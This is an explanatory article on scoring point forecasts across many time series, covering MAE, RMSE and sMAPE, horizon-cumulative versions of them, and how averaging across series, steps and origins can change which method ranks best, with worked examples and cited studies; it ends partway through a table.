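# Scoring point forecasts across many time series: cumulative RMSE, MAE and sMAPE, and the pitfalls of sMAPE

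## Forecast errors and the three measures

A time series is a run of measurements at regular intervals, such as a household's daily electricity use or a shop's weekly sales of one product. A forecasting method takes the values up to some date and predicts the values after it. To test a method, researchers hold back the last stretch of data, have the method forecast it, and compare the forecasts with the actual values. A large test produces millions of errors, or differences between forecast and actual values, so researchers summarize them with a few averages. Three very common ones in forecasting studies are mean absolute error (MAE), root mean squared error (RMSE) and symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE). Which of two methods scores better can depend on which measure is used and how it is averaged.

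### From forecasts to a table of errors

A point forecast predicts a future value with a single number rather than a range or a probability distribution. The forecast origin is the last time whose data the forecaster may use. The periods after the origin are called steps and are numbered k = 1, 2 and so on, up to the horizon H, the last step the method forecasts. For daily data with a Sunday origin and H = 30, step 1 is the Monday and step 30 falls a little over four weeks later.

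The error at one step is the actual value minus the forecast, e = y − f, so over-forecasts give negative errors and under-forecasts give positive ones. For example, if the actual value is 8 and the forecast was 10, the error is −2. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, and Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, use this convention, but many forecasters do not. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen, in the textbook chapter *Error measures*, subtract the actual value from the forecast, so over-forecasts give positive errors, which they consider more intuitive. Signed errors from two sources can be compared directly only if both use the same convention. The choice doesn't affect MAE, RMSE or sMAPE, because all three discard the sign.

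One series and one origin give H errors per method. Most tests use many series, and many also move the origin forward and forecast again each time, so that the result does not depend on one lucky or unlucky month. Hewamalage and colleagues call this a rolling origin, as opposed to a fixed one.

Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, tested 24 forecasting set-ups on the daily electricity use of 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. Each set-up forecast the next 30 days from each of 48 weekly origins, giving 38 × 48 × 30 = 54,720 errors per set-up. Before computing any score, Neupane's code checked that every set-up had forecast the same combinations of house, origin and step. Without this check, a method with missing forecasts on hard days could look better than it is. Because the origins are 7 days apart and the horizon is 30 days, each set-up forecast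 most days four or five times, each time at a different step.

Sprangers, Mergenthaler Canseco and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale in *The Nixtlaverse*, with 30,490 series of daily Walmart store sales, three origins and 28 steps, or about 2.56 million errors per method. Their software keeps the forecasts in one long table, with one row per combination of series, date and origin, and one column per method. Let e(i, t, k) be the error on series i, from origin t, at step k. Any overall score is some way of averaging over i, t and k.

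### Three series and two methods

The following invented example has three series, one forecast origin, four steps and two methods, P and Q.

| Series | | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Actual | 1000 | 1020 | 1040 | 1060 |
| | P forecasts | 990 | 1000 | 1010 | 1020 |
| | Q forecasts | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| B | Actual | 50 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| | P forecasts | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
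| | Q forecasts | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | Actual | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| | P forecasts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Q forecasts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Series A has large values that rise steadily. P forecasts too small a rise, and Q forecasts none. Series B fluctuates around 50. Series C resembles the sales of a slow-selling spare part, with zeros in half the periods, and Q forecasts zero throughout.

### MAE, RMSE and sMAPE on one series

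Take the n errors of one method on one series. To get the MAE, drop the signs and average:

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

The signs have to go before the summing. Errors of 2 and −2 would otherwise cancel and pass for perfection.

For the mean squared error (MSE), square each error and then average. The RMSE is the square root of that:

MSE = (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n

RMSE = √MSE

If the data are in kilowatt-hours, the MAE is in kilowatt-hours too, but the MSE is in squared kilowatt-hours, which are hard to interpret. Taking the square root restores the original unit. Hodson (2022) notes in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)* that this does not change how the measure ranks competing models.

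Percentage measures have no unit. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average of

100 |y − f| / |y|

over the n forecasts, so it expresses each error as a percentage of the actual value. It breaks down when an actual value is zero. The sMAPE, which exists in several versions, puts the forecast into the denominator as well. Here it is always the average of

200 |y − f| / (|y| + |f|)

which amounts to the error as a percentage of the midpoint between actual and forecast when both are positive. It runs from 0 to 200%. Neupane reports sMAPE instead of MAPE because some of the Erbil homes had days with no metered consumption at all.

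On series B the calculation runs as follows.

| Step | Actual | P: error | P: squared | P: sMAPE term | Q: error | Q: squared | Q: sMAPE term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −5 | 25 | 9.5% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 40 | −15 | 225 | 31.6% | −10 | 100 | 22.2% |
| 3 | 50 | −5 | 25 | 9.5% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 60 | 5 | 25 | 8.7% | 10 | 100 | 18.2% |

P's absolute errors add up to 30, so its MAE is 7.5. Its squared errors add up to 300, which gives an MSE of 75 and an RMSE of 8.66, and its sMAPE is 14.8%. Q comes out at 5, 7.07 and 10.1%. All three measures prefer Q here. (MAPE agrees, at 16.5% for P and 10.4% for Q.)

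MAE is in the units of the series, so it means little to a reader who does not know the level of the series. An MAE of 7.5 is large for series B but would be small for series A. In Neupane's test, forecasts for the first seven days from TimesFM-2.5, a pre-trained forecasting model, had an MAE of 5.52 kWh per day and an sMAPE of 30.0%. Repeating the value from the same weekday of the previous week gave 7.05 kWh and 38.2%. The MAE is the useful figure for sizing a transformer, while the sMAPE allows at least a rough comparison with studies of other homes or of things other than electricity.

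Squaring gives larger errors more weight. P's largest error on series B is 15, at step 2. It makes up half of the total absolute error (15 of 30) but three quarters of the total squared error (225 of 300). An error three times as large adds three times as much to the average in MAE, but nine times as much to the average of squared errors in MSE and RMSE.

### How far apart MAE and RMSE can lie

For any set of n errors,

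MAE ≤ RMSE ≤ √n × MAE

The left-hand inequality holds because MSE minus the square of MAE is the variance of the absolute errors, which cannot be negative. MAE and RMSE are equal only when that variance is zero, meaning all the errors have the same size. The right-hand inequality holds because, for a fixed total absolute error of n × MAE, the sum of the squared errors is largest when one error accounts for the whole total and the others are zero. In that case, RMSE is exactly √n × MAE.

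Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, recount a demonstration by Willmott and Matsuura using sets of four errors. Every set has an MAE of 2.0, but the RMSE ranges from 2.0, when all four errors have size 2, to 4.0, when one error has size 8 and the other three are zero.

When the errors add up to zero, the upper limit on RMSE drops to √(n/2) × MAE. A method reaches this limit when its only nonzero errors are two of equal size and opposite sign. For example, Q's errors on series B are 0, −10, 0 and 10, so its MAE is 5 and its RMSE is √2 × 5 ≈ 7.07.

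Readers can also use the lower bound to check published results without data or code. *When Error Metrics Contradict* (2026), a technical note, applies it to a 2025 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence Review* and finds RMSE below MAE on five datasets. One row lists an MAE of 57.99 and an RMSE of 6.95, which cannot both be correct for the same errors.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to report RMSE or MAE. In *Climate and Other Models May Be More Accurate Than Reported*, Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura (2017) urge scientists to stop using RMSE as a measure of average error. They argue that it overstates the average error, and does so erratically, because a few outliers can raise it while the MAE falls. Outliers can have this effect, but "overstates" assumes that the MAE is the true average, which is the point in dispute. Chai and Draxler reply that the MAE can also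 vary while the RMSE stays fixed. They add that RMSE describes the spread well when errors are normally distributed. In their simulations with a true standard deviation of 1, samples of 100 or more errors gave an RMSE within 5% of that value. Hodson recommends RMSE for normal errors and MAE for errors with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails. This seems sensible, but it requires the forecaster to know something about the errors beforehand.

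### Accuracy and bias

MAE, RMSE and sMAPE measure accuracy, meaning how close the forecasts come to the actual values. Bias, by contrast, is whether the forecasts are too high or too low on average. It is usually measured by the mean error, which is the average of the signed errors. With e = y − f, a positive mean error means the forecasts are too low on average.

Kolassa and his co-authors compare two forecasts for demand that alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. The first is a flat 11, so its errors alternate between −1 and 1, its mean error is 0 and its MAE is 1. The second alternates between 9.5 and 11.5. It is always half a unit too low, so it is biased, with a mean error of 0.5, but its MAE is also 0.5, half that of the flat forecast. Which forecast is better depends on what it is used for. A buyer who orders once for all ten months would want the flat forecast, because its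 total is exactly right, while someone planning month by month would probably want the other.

The same ten months show how squaring errors can let a single odd month reverse a ranking. If one actual value changes from 10 to 20 and the forecasts stay the same, the MAE becomes 1.8 for the flat forecast and 1.5 for the alternating one, so the alternating forecast still has the lower MAE. The MSEs become 9 and 11.25, so the flat forecast now has the lower MSE.

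MSE equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors (workshop slides *Forecast Quality*, 2026). On series B, P has a mean error of −5 and an MSE of 75, of which 25 comes from bias and 50 from variance. Q has no bias and an MSE of 50. Both forecasts are flat lines, so their errors have the same variance, and P's higher MSE comes entirely from its being five units too high on average.

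Forecasts can therefore score well on accuracy and still be seriously biased. Of the five methods that Sprangers and colleagues ran on the Walmart data, a neural network called NHITS had the best average score on a rescaled form of MAE. But its forecasts at the last origin added up to only 70% of actual sales, so a retailer who chose a method by that score alone would have run short of stock. The forecasts were probably low because absolute error favours the median of the possible outcomes, which is often zero for slow-selling products.

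Scoring a whole table of errors requires two more choices. The first is whether to score each step separately or pool the steps from the first up to some point in the horizon. Neupane pools them, reporting scores for day 1, days 1 to 7 and days 1 to 30, each averaged over all 48 origins. The second is how to combine errors across series, since an error of 10 may be 1% of the actual value, as for P at the first step of series A, or 25%, as for Q at the second step of series B.

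## Accumulating errors over the forecast horizon

A per-step measure uses only the errors at one step k, while a horizon-cumulative measure uses every error from step 1 to step h. Calculating the cumulative measure for h = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a curve whose last point is the score for the whole horizon.

### The formulas and how to update them

For one series and one origin, let e₁, e₂ and so on be the errors at successive steps. The three cumulative measures are

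cMAE(h) = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₕ|) / h

cRMSE(h) = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₕ²) / h)

csMAPE(h) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₕ) / h

where sₖ is the sMAPE term at step k.

The names cMAE, cRMSE and csMAPE are not standard, but their formulas are the ordinary ones with n set to h. Many published scores are cumulative errors at the final step of the horizon, H. The forecasting library AutoGluon averages errors over steps 1 to H. *Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters* (2026) computes sMAPE over all 52 weeks of the horizon for each of 716 series, then averages across the series. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), which compares Google's TimesFM-3 with classical methods on simulated data, reports MAPE averaged over steps 1 to 12.

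Nobody has to add up the whole sum again at each step. Multiplying the previous average by h − 1 turns it back into a sum, so

cMAE(h) = ((h − 1) × cMAE(h − 1) + |eₕ|) / h

The same rule works for csMAPE, with sₕ in place of |eₕ|. Rearranging it shows how far one new error can move the average:

cMAE(h) − cMAE(h − 1) = (|eₕ| − cMAE(h − 1)) / h

At step 30, an error 30 units above the previous running average raises that average by one unit. Late steps therefore barely change a cumulative curve, even when the forecasts have become useless.

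A reader with only the cumulative figures can recover the absolute error at each step, since |eₕ| = h × cMAE(h) − (h − 1) × cMAE(h − 1). But the multiplication magnifies rounding errors, so if a table gives cMAE to two decimals, the recovered error at step 30 can be off by almost 0.3.

For RMSE, the squares have to be accumulated before the root is taken:

cRMSE(h) = √(((h − 1) × cRMSE(h − 1)² + eₕ²) / h)

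On series A, method P has errors of 10, 20, 30 and 40. After three steps, its mean squared error is 466.7 and its cRMSE is 21.6. The fourth step brings the mean squared error to (3 × 466.7 + 1600) / 4 = 750, which gives a cRMSE of 27.4. Applying the MAE rule to the roots would give (3 × 21.6 + 40) / 4 = 26.2, which is too low. Averaging the four per-step RMSEs gives 25, which is even further off. With one series and one origin, the RMSE at a single step is the absolute error, so this average is the MAE.

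*Automated lag-selection for multi-step univariate time series forecast using Bayesian Optimization* (2024), a study of monthly rainfall in Bangladesh, prints a square root over the whole sum in its sMAPE formula, probably by mistake. Taken literally, the formula gives lower scores over longer horizons even when the error at each step is the same. A method with an sMAPE term of 20% at every step would score 44.7% over one step and 12.9% over twelve.

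### A change of lead on series A

On series A, Q happens to be exactly right at step 1 and then falls behind.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: absolute error | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Q: absolute error | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| P: cMAE | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Q: cMAE | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| P: cRMSE | 10 | 15.8 | 21.6 | 27.4 |
| Q: cRMSE | 0 | 14.1 | 25.8 | 37.4 |
| P: csMAPE | 1.005% | 1.493% | 1.971% | 2.440% |
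| Q: csMAPE | 0% | 0.990% | 1.967% | 2.932% |

When each step is scored separately, the two methods tie at step 2 and P has the lower error from step 3 on. Their cMAE is equal at step 3, and P's is lower only at step 4, because the average still includes Q's perfect first forecast. P's cRMSE is already lower at step 3, since squaring gives more weight to Q's error of 40. Q's csMAPE is still lower at step 3, by 0.004 percentage points.

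The delay can be much longer than one step. Suppose the gap between two methods' absolute errors changes by the same amount at every step and passes through zero at step c. The gap at step k is then proportional to k − c, and the sum of the gaps up to step h is proportional to h(h + 1)/2 − hc, which is zero at h = 2c − 1. On series A, c is 2, so the cumulative errors tie at step 3. If c were 10, they would not tie until step 19. In a test with a horizon of 14, cMAE would then be lower for the method with the larger error at every step from 11 onwards.

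Cumulative scores also make distant forecasts look better than they are. P's error at step 4 is 40, but its cMAE(4) is 25. When errors grow in proportion to the step, as P's do, cMAE(h) is (h + 1)/2 times the error at step 1, so over a long horizon it is about half the error at the last step.

Pooling steps has the advantage of making the figures less noisy. Q's absolute errors on series B are 0, 10, 0 and 10, but four errors are too few to show that Q is good at odd-numbered steps. Its cMAE varies less, at 0, 5, 3.3 and 5. With thousands of series or many origins, the per-step averages are already stable, so there is less reason to pool.

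### Tables by horizon, and rankings that change

Makridakis and Hibon's report on the M3 competition of 2000, which compared forecasting methods on 3,003 series, tabulated sMAPE both at single steps and as averages over steps 1 to k for several values of k. This layout lets a reader see whether the most accurate method changes along the horizon, as well as which is most accurate overall. The report's sMAPE formula had no absolute-value signs in the denominator.

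An earlier study by the same two researchers shows what the overall result can hide. Makridakis and Hibon (1991), in *Exponential smoothing*, ran three versions of that method on 1,001 series. Exponential smoothing forecasts from a weighted average of past values in which recent values count most. The single version gives a flat forecast, Holt's version adds a straight-line trend, and the damped version adds a trend that gradually levels off. These are their MAPEs, in percent, with the most common way of choosing starting values:

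| Method | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Step 12 | Step 18 | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 8.7 | 13.3 | 19.7 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 26.1 | 17.0 |
| Holt | 8.7 | 12.9 | 21.3 | 22.7 | 21.3 | 33.6 | 19.8 |
| Damped | 8.5 | 12.4 | 18.5 | 18.1 | 17.2 | 27.4 | 17.0 |

Single and damped smoothing tie at 17.0% over all steps, but damped smoothing leads at steps 1, 3 and 6, and single smoothing at steps 8, 12 and 18. The leads at steps 8 and 12 are small enough to be luck. The switch may also reflect a change in the data, because the yearly series in this collection stop at step 6 and the quarterly ones at step 8. Single smoothing may suit monthly series better at any horizon.

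Holt's method gives cleaner evidence. It beats single smoothing by 0.4 points at step 3 but loses by 1.6 points at step 6, and both columns cover yearly, quarterly and monthly series. Its deficit then grows from 4.4 points at step 12 to 7.5 at step 18, where both columns cover only monthly series. Extending a straight trend helps for a few periods but makes forecasts worse over a year and a half.

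González and Parada (2026), in *An Adaptive Model Selection Framework for Demand Forecasting under Horizon-Induced Degradation*, studied how to choose a forecasting model for each of many products when the models' ranking changes with the horizon. Their selection rule adjusts each model's test errors to account for the longer horizons at which the model will be used. They tested it on Walmart, M3, M4 and M5 data, forecasting twelve steps ahead. It picked the best model for individual horizons more often than other rules did, but in aggregate it was statistically no better than the best rule using a single error measure. Changes in ranking therefore seem common enough for a rule to exploit, though the gain over the whole horizon is small. The adjustment assumes that errors will keep growing as they did in the test, which would not hold if demand changed suddenly.

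Forecasters still mostly report a single error figure, computed across all forecast steps and all series at once. *ModelRadar* (Cerqueira et al., 2025) and *Forecasting with Deep Learning: Beyond Average of Average of Average Performance* (2024) both describe this practice.

### Unequal numbers of forecasts

In the table above, the MAPE of single smoothing falls from 19.7% at step 6 to 16.9% at step 12. Forecasts do not normally improve with distance, so most of the fall probably comes from the yearly and quarterly series dropping out.

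The worked example reproduces the effect if series A ends after step 2 and series B continues to step 4. P's mean absolute error over the available series would then be 7.5 at step 1, 17.5 at step 2, and 5 at steps 3 and 4. The error falls after step 2 because series A, which has the larger values, is no longer in the average, not because P's forecasts improve.

Unequal numbers also make "the average over steps 1 to h" ambiguous. One can pool all the errors, so that each error counts once, or average the per-step scores, so that each step counts once. In the shortened example, pooling gives 60 / 6 = 10 and averaging the four per-step scores gives 8.75. If nₖ is the number of errors at step k and MAEₖ their mean absolute size, the pooled version is

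cMAE(h) = (n₁MAE₁ + … + nₕMAEₕ) / (n₁ + … + nₕ)

and the simple updating rule no longer applies unless the counts go into it.

Pooling every error gives more weight to series with longer horizons. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reports a forecasting competition with 1,001 series. Each method forecast 181 yearly series 6 steps ahead, 203 quarterly series 8 steps ahead and 617 monthly series 18 steps ahead, which makes 13,816 forecasts per method. Monthly series are 62% of the series but supply 80% of the forecasts, so pooling favours the method that handles monthly data best. The M3 forecasts are similarly uneven. In Bergmeir and Hyndman's *M3Forecast* data set, every series has 18 columns, with missing-value marks in the columns beyond its horizon. Software that skips those marks when it averages a column will mix the series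 in the same way without warning.

The number of series averaged can also differ between methods. Makridakis and colleagues, for example, left a few series with a MAPE above 1000% out of their tables of MAPE and MSE. A rule like this makes a method that occasionally fails badly look better than it is, because it removes those failures from the method's score.

### Several origins

With a rolling origin, each step has one error per origin. In *Automatic time series forecasting*, Hyndman averages the squared errors at each step over all origins, then averages those per-step MSEs over steps 1 to h. The square root of this average is the cRMSE(h) for many origins. Hyndman suggests choosing the model with either the lowest MSE at the one step that matters or the lowest average MSE over steps 1 to h.

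His formula stops moving the origin h periods before the end of the data, so every step has the same number of errors. For example, if a series has 100 values, the first origin is 60 and h = 10, then the last origin is 90 and each step has 31 errors. Using every forecast with a known outcome would instead give 40 errors at step 1 and 31 at step 10. The nine extra errors at step 1 would all come from the end of the series, and if those periods were unusually hard to predict, step 1 would look harder than it is.

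With equal counts, MAE and sMAPE are the same whether one averages over steps or over origins first. RMSE is too, provided that the root comes last. If two origins have RMSEs of 10 and 30 over the same steps, their average is 20, but the RMSE of all the errors together is 22.4.

### Weighting the steps

An ordinary cumulative measure gives steps 1 to h equal weight. For users who care more about the near future, AutoGluon accepts one weight per step and multiplies each error by it before averaging, or each squared error for RMSE. If the weights average 1, the MAE stays on its usual scale. On series A, weights of 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 give P and Q the same weighted MAE of 20, although P has the lower unweighted MAE, 25 against 30. Any steeper weighting towards step 1 would give Q the lower weighted MAE.

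Averaging the cMAE curve accidentally gives early steps more weight, because the error at step 1 enters all four values and the error at step 4 enters only the last. The four steps get weights of 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%. This makes Q appear better than P, with a mean cMAE of 15 against 17.5. The last point of the curve is already the average over all four steps, so it needs no further averaging.

### Errors accumulated over dates

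Economists also use "cumulative" for an error measure computed at a fixed step, such as one quarter ahead, as forecast dates are added one after another. *Reservoir Computing for Macroeconomic Forecasting with Mixed Frequency Data* (Ballarin, Dellaportas and colleagues, 2022) uses a cumulative root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE, another name for RMSE) of this kind for forecasts of US economic growth.

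Unlike cRMSE(h), which shows how far ahead a method did badly, the curve shows when it did badly. In one of their tests, the models are fitted to data up to the end of 2007 and then forecast through the financial crisis and on to the end of 2019. Early errors can affect the average for years. If a method missed growth by 2 points in the first quarter and by 0.5 points in every quarter after that, its cumulative RMSFE would be 1.09 after four quarters and still 0.57 after 48. The curves for two methods can therefore stay far apart long after the methods have begun to forecast equally well.

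### The error of a total

A shop whose supplier takes four weeks to deliver has to order for the total demand over those four weeks, known as lead-time demand. What counts then is the error of the sum, in which opposite errors cancel. Prestwich, Tarim and colleagues (2014), in *Intermittency and Obsolescence*, describe the cumulative forecast error (CFE), which is simply the sum of the signed errors:

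CFE(h) = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₕ

Series B shows how much this differs from cMAE.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: error | −5 | −15 | −5 | 5 |
| P: CFE | −5 | −20 | −25 | −20 |
| P: cMAE | 5 | 10 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Q: error | 0 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Q: CFE | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Q: cMAE | 0 | 5 | 3.3 | 5 |

Actual demand over the four steps is 200. Q forecasts a total of 200 and P a total of 220. Q's CFE is zero, although its cMAE is 5. Dividing the CFE by the average value of the series gives a scaled cumulative error that can be compared across products. For P it is −20 / 50 = −0.4, so ordering to P's forecast would leave a surplus of two fifths of one period's average demand.

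The size of the CFE cannot exceed h × cMAE(h), and it reaches that limit only when no two errors have opposite signs. This happens on series A, where P's total is 100 too low and Q's is 120 too low. In general, a stock planner can work out only the worst case for the total from a published cMAE. For this reason, González and Parada add a measure of how closely the total forecast matches total demand, which they argue MAE and RMSE do not capture.

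A CFE of zero can also mislead because it ignores timing. A shop following Q's forecasts would have ten unsold units after step 2 and keep them until step 4. AutoGluon's experimental weighted cumulative discrepancy measures the gap between the running totals at every step. With equal penalties for surplus and shortage, it is the average size of the CFE over the steps, which is 17.5 for P and 5 for Q. The user can raise the penalty for shortages if running out costs more than overstocking. Periods in stock, a measure Prestwich and colleagues also describe, multiplies each surplus by the number of periods it would stay unsold. It is 70 for P and 20 for Q.

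Prestwich and colleagues needed sums rather than averages for a different reason. They compared three methods on a spare part that nobody will order again. As the periods without demand go on, all three forecasts and their MAEs approach zero, so the methods look equally good in the long run, but the sums of their errors differ. The TSB forecast shrinks by a fixed fraction β each period from its starting value f₀, and its absolute errors add up to f₀/β. With f₀ = 2 and β = 0.1, that is 20 unwanted parts. The HES forecast shrinks so slowly, roughly in proportion to 1 over the elapsed time, that the sum grows without limit. The LES forecast falls to zero in a straight line, and its total stops growing when it reaches zero.

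## Averaging scores across many series

A test on many series gives each method one cumulative score per series. To get a single number for each method, researchers either average its series scores or pool its errors from all series and compute the measure once. Papers and software use both calculations, often under the same name.

### Where the two orders agree and where they differ

The order makes no difference for MAE if every series has the same number of errors. P's MAEs on series A, B and C are 25, 7.5 and 0.75, which average 11.1. Its twelve absolute errors add up to 133, and 133 / 12 is also 11.1. The same is true of sMAPE, which is also a plain average with one term per forecast, but not of RMSE.

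| | Series A | Series B | Series C | Mean of the three | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: MAE | 25 | 7.5 | 0.75 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Q: MAE | 30 | 5 | 0.75 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| P: RMSE | 27.4 | 8.7 | 0.9 | 12.3 | 16.6 |
| Q: RMSE | 37.4 | 7.1 | 1.1 | 15.2 | 22.0 |

Write rᵢ for the RMSE on series i. With equal horizons, the square of the pooled RMSE is the average of the rᵢ², and so

pooled RMSE² = (mean of the rᵢ)² + variance of the rᵢ

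The pooled figure is therefore never below the mean of the series RMSEs, and equals it only if the method has the same RMSE on every series. For P, the squared mean of 151.4 and the variance of 123.9 add up to 275.3, and the square root of that is 16.6.

The two orders can also rank methods differently. Suppose method X has an RMSE of 10 on each of two series, while method Y has 2 on one and 16 on the other. Y has the lower mean, 9 against 10, but the higher pooled RMSE, 11.4 against 10. Pooling penalizes a method for concentrating its errors in a few series, which is sensible if one very bad forecast does more harm than several mediocre ones.

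When every series has the same number of errors, taking the square root later in the averaging either raises the score or leaves it unchanged. P's three scores all come from the same twelve squared errors. Taking the root of each squared error before averaging gives the MAE, 11.1. Taking the root of each series' mean squared error and then averaging gives 12.3, and taking the root of the overall mean gives 16.6.

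*Interpretable PM2.5 Forecasting for Urban Air Quality* (Gondal, Ul Qudous and colleagues, 2026) reports both pooled RMSE and mean weekly RMSE for hourly estimates of fine-particle pollution in Beijing. It uses 23 weekly forecasts of one series, but the arithmetic is the same as for 23 series. SARIMAX, a statistical model with seasonal terms and outside inputs, had a pooled RMSE of 46.88 micrograms per cubic metre and a mean weekly RMSE of 41.66. Prophet, which adds up a trend, seasonal patterns and the same inputs, had 51.13 and 49.15. SARIMAX therefore led by 4.3 on pooled RMSE and by 7.5 on mean weekly RMSE. Its weekly RMSEs varied more than Prophet's (standard deviation 21.8 against 14.9), so pooling raised its score more.

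### Unequal horizons and missing values

When series have different numbers of errors, the two orders of averaging give different results for MAE and sMAPE too. Pooling gives more weight to series with more forecasts, such as the monthly ones in the 1982 competition, whereas averaging the series scores weights every series equally.

Suppose the first two actual values of series A are missing. P's remaining errors there are 30 and 40, so its MAE on series A rises from 25 to 35. The average of its three series MAEs therefore rises from 11.1 to 14.4, but the pooled MAE falls to 103 / 10 = 10.3 because series A now supplies only two of the ten errors.

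Four of the 23 weeks in the Beijing test had missing hours, and one of them had only 48 usable hours out of 168. An hour in that week counts 3.5 times as much in the weekly average as an hour in a full week. This is enough to reverse one close ranking. After a running correction for bias, the neural model NeuralProphet had a lower pooled MAE than Prophet (37.62 versus 37.69) but a higher weekly average (38.29 versus 38.07). These differences are too small to justify choosing one model over the other.

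If the gaps are accidental, such as those caused by meter failures, averaging by series keeps the intended balance between series. But a score based on a handful of errors, which may mostly reflect luck, then counts as much as one based on hundreds. Pooling makes more sense when the longer series represent more of what the user cares about.

Darts, a forecasting library from Unit8, lets users supply their own function for combining scores across series and gives NumPy's nanmean as an example. Because nanmean skips undefined values, two methods' averages will cover different series if a measure is undefined on a series for only one method.

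### How scale decides the result

Even with equal horizons, the series do not have equal influence. These are the shares that each series contributes to P's totals:

| | Series A | Series B | Series C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of MAEs | 75% | 23% | 2% |
| Sum of squared errors | 91% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Sum of sMAPEs | 2% | 11% | 87% |

P's overall MAE comes mostly from series A, which has the largest values. Its average sMAPE is 44.6%, although its sMAPE is 2.4% on series A and 14.8% on series B. Most of that average comes from series C, whose zeros produce terms of 200%.

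A large series' influence on the average MAE can depend entirely on the choice of units. If series A were measured in thousands, P's MAE on it would be 0.025 and Q's 0.03. Over the three series, P would then average 2.8 and Q 1.9, so Q would have the lower average even though no forecast had changed. When all series share a unit that matters to the user, such as kilowatt-hours or dollars, their differences in scale are real and may be worth reflecting in the score. AutoGluon's *Forecasting Time Series* recommends scale-dependent measures to users who care more about series with large values, such as popular products. This reasoning does not justify an average that mixes dollars, tonnes and numbers of passengers.

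Five of the 1,001 series in the 1982 forecasting competition dominated its RMSE rankings, while the other 996 had little effect. Chris Chatfield found this in 1988 when he re-examined the data, two years after Arnold Zellner had argued that a Bayesian method was the most accurate in the competition because it had the lowest RMSE. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, recount the episode as a reason to test the error measures themselves.

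### Medians, ranks and weights

A mean is not the only way to summarize the series scores. The worked example's MAEs give a different result under each of three summaries:

| | P | Q | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the series MAEs | 11.1 | 11.9 | P |
| Median of the series MAEs | 7.5 | 5 | Q |
| Mean rank (1 = lower MAE) | 1.5 | 1.5 | Tie |

The median here is the score on series B. Q's MAE on series A could rise from 30 to 3,000 and its median would still be 5. This protects the summary against a recording mistake or one unusual series, but it also hides real failures. Armstrong and Collopy describe the median as an extreme form of trimming. Medians are also harder to combine than means. A reader who has the means for monthly and quarterly series and the number of series in each group can calculate the overall mean, but the two medians and counts are not enough to calculate the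 overall median.

To compute a mean rank, researchers rank the methods on each series and average each method's ranks. No series can dominate because ranks have no scale, but ranking discards the size of every difference. P's lead of 5 on series A counts the same as Q's lead of 2.5 on series B. Ranks also depend on which other methods are in the test. If a method R with MAEs of 27, 9 and 0.9 is added, Q drops to third place on series A. Its mean rank becomes 1.83 while P's stays at 1.5, although neither method's forecasts have changed.

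*Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters* reports both mean sMAPE and mean rank for eight models on its 716 series. The seasonal naive forecast has a lower mean sMAPE than Prophet (20.88% against 21.41%), but Prophet has a clearly better mean rank (4.3 against 5.15). Prophet probably had the smaller error on most series but a very large error on some. It might therefore be a reasonable choice for a grid operator who will check the forecasts by eye, but perhaps not for one who will run all 716 unattended.

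A mean can give series different weights. A plain mean weights them all equally, which gives large data sets most of the influence. In the ModelRadar study, Cerqueira et al. averaged over 75,797 series from four collections. The M4 competition supplied 72,000 of these, or 95% of the weight, and a tourism collection supplied 793. Averaging within each collection first and then across the four would give each collection 25%, and a tourism series would count about 91 times as much as an M4 series. Equal weight per data set suits a question about how a method performs on different kinds of data, but it makes the result depend heavily on how the series were grouped.

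Weighting by value counts each series in proportion to its total sales or consumption. The actual values of series A, B and C total 4,120, 200 and 3. With these weights, P's average sMAPE drops from 44.6% to 3.1% because series A has 95% of the weight. This suits a business whose losses from forecast errors are proportional to volume, but it makes the forecasts for small products almost irrelevant to the score.

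### Armstrong and Collopy's comparison of measures

Armstrong and Collopy took 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the 1982 competition, all of them economic or demographic. They split the annual series into five subsamples of 18 and the quarterly series into five of about 20. They then ranked 11 forecasting methods on the annual series and 13 on the quarterly ones, using six measures. These were RMSE, MAPE, the median absolute percentage error (MdAPE), and three measures that compare a method with the naive forecast. Of these three, Percent Better is the share of series on which the method has the smaller error, while GMRAE and MdRAE are the geometric mean and the median of the ratio of the method's absolute error to the naive forecast's.

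Their main criterion was reliability, meaning whether a measure ranks the methods similarly on different samples of series. They computed the rank correlation between each pair of subsamples, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, and averaged the results over short and long horizons. They also averaged the six rankings into a consensus and checked how closely each measure's ranking on the full sample matched it.

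| Measure | Reliability | Series needed | Correlation with consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.20 | 170 | 0.62 |
| MdAPE | 0.40 | 55 | 0.89 |
| MAPE | 0.50 | 49 | 0.90 |
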